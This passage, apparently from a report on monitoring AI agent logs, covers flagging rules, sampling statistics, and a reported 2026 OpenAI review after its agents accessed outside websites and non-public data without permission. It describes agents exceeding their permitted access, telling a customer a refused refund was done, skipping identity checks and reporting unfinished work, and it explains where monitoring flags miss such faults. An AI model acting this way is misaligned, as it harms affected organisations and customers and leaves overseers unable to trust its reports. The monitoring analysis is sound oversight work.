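A second stage can group the flagged runs before anyone reads them. If a payment service goes down for an hour, hundreds of runs may contain the same timeout, and a person needs to read only a few to find the cause. The team could then run rule checks or a judge on the remaining runs and have people read the cases that look most serious. For reports of finished work, a word-frequency detector could add another signal with almost no extra compute.

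In an invented example, 200 of the 10,000 daily runs are faulty, and the four rules flag 700 runs, including 120 of the faulty ones. The rules then have a recall of 60% and a precision of 17%. The other 80 faulty runs are among the 9,300 unflagged runs, which nobody will look at unless the team also takes a random sample.

If a share *q* of the unflagged runs is faulty, the chance that a random sample of *m* runs contains at least one of them is

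1 − (1 − *q*)ᵐ

With 80 faulty runs in 9,300, a sample of 100 has a 42% chance of containing none. If the reviewers find none, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3% of the unflagged runs are faulty, which could still be 270 runs. If a rarer fault, such as a dangerous action, occurs in one run a day and sets off no flag, the reviewers would need more than two months of daily samples to have an even chance of seeing it.

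The four signals also systematically miss some kinds of failure. If the payment tool returns "refund refused" in a normal response and the agent tells the customer that the refund is complete, the run is fast, cheap and free of errors and repeats. The same is true when an agent skips an identity check. Short runs can be the worst ones, as in Zhao and colleagues' coding data and on the easiest tasks in Advani's AppWorld runs. The limits on duration and cost are based on typical runs, so a fault that makes every run slow or expensive will not stand out.

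The team needs checks that don't depend on a run looking unusual, such as a database query after every refund. It can also plant faults and count how many its flags miss. Reviewers should record whether each case came from a flag or from the random sample, because the team can estimate how common a fault is among unflagged runs only from the random sample.

### Fifty petabytes of agent records

In autumn 2026, OpenAI had to search old records for actions that nobody had noticed at the time. Its agents had accessed outside websites without permission, including a portal for Australian Medicare statistics. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026) reports that the company had alerted more than 100 organisations and was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data.

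OpenAI's agent review was costing more than $500,000 a day, according to a Guardian report of October 3 summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026). OpenAI had just told the government of New South Wales that its agents had accessed a state website and non-public data on past bushfires in June. OpenAI discovered the access on September 29 and told the government after a 48-hour review, so nearly all of the delay came before the discovery.

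IT之家's *旗下智能体频繁闯祸，OpenAI每天要烧掉超50万美元来调查* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report, quotes OpenAI as saying that it is going back through its records month by month and using AI to sift them. The company concentrates on records of models accessing or changing websites, and on actions involving passwords, API access and other sensitive credentials. It plans to add computing power as its methods improve.

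OpenAI calculated that if all the data were plain English, one person reading 240 words a minute without a break would need about 66 million years to read it. The arithmetic works if a word takes up six bytes, including the space. Having a language model read everything would be too expensive. At four bytes per token, 50 petabytes is 12.5 quadrillion tokens. Even at an assumed price of 10 cents per million tokens, reading them once would cost $1.25 billion, which equals the review's daily budget for nearly seven years.

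Much of that volume may be repetition, because each prompt contains the previous ones and a company that stores every prompt in full stores the same text many times. In the earlier 50-step example, storing each message only once would make the record about 27 times smaller. The reports don't say how OpenAI stores its records or how much of the 50 petabytes is text.

Searching for website access and credentials suits the harm that OpenAI is looking for. Flags for duration, cost, errors and loops could easily have missed these runs, since an agent can read a private file quickly and without errors. But a targeted search won't find an agent that reported work it hadn't done, and it may miss an intrusion by a route that the search terms don't cover. It also can't find tool calls that weren't recorded, however much the company spends.
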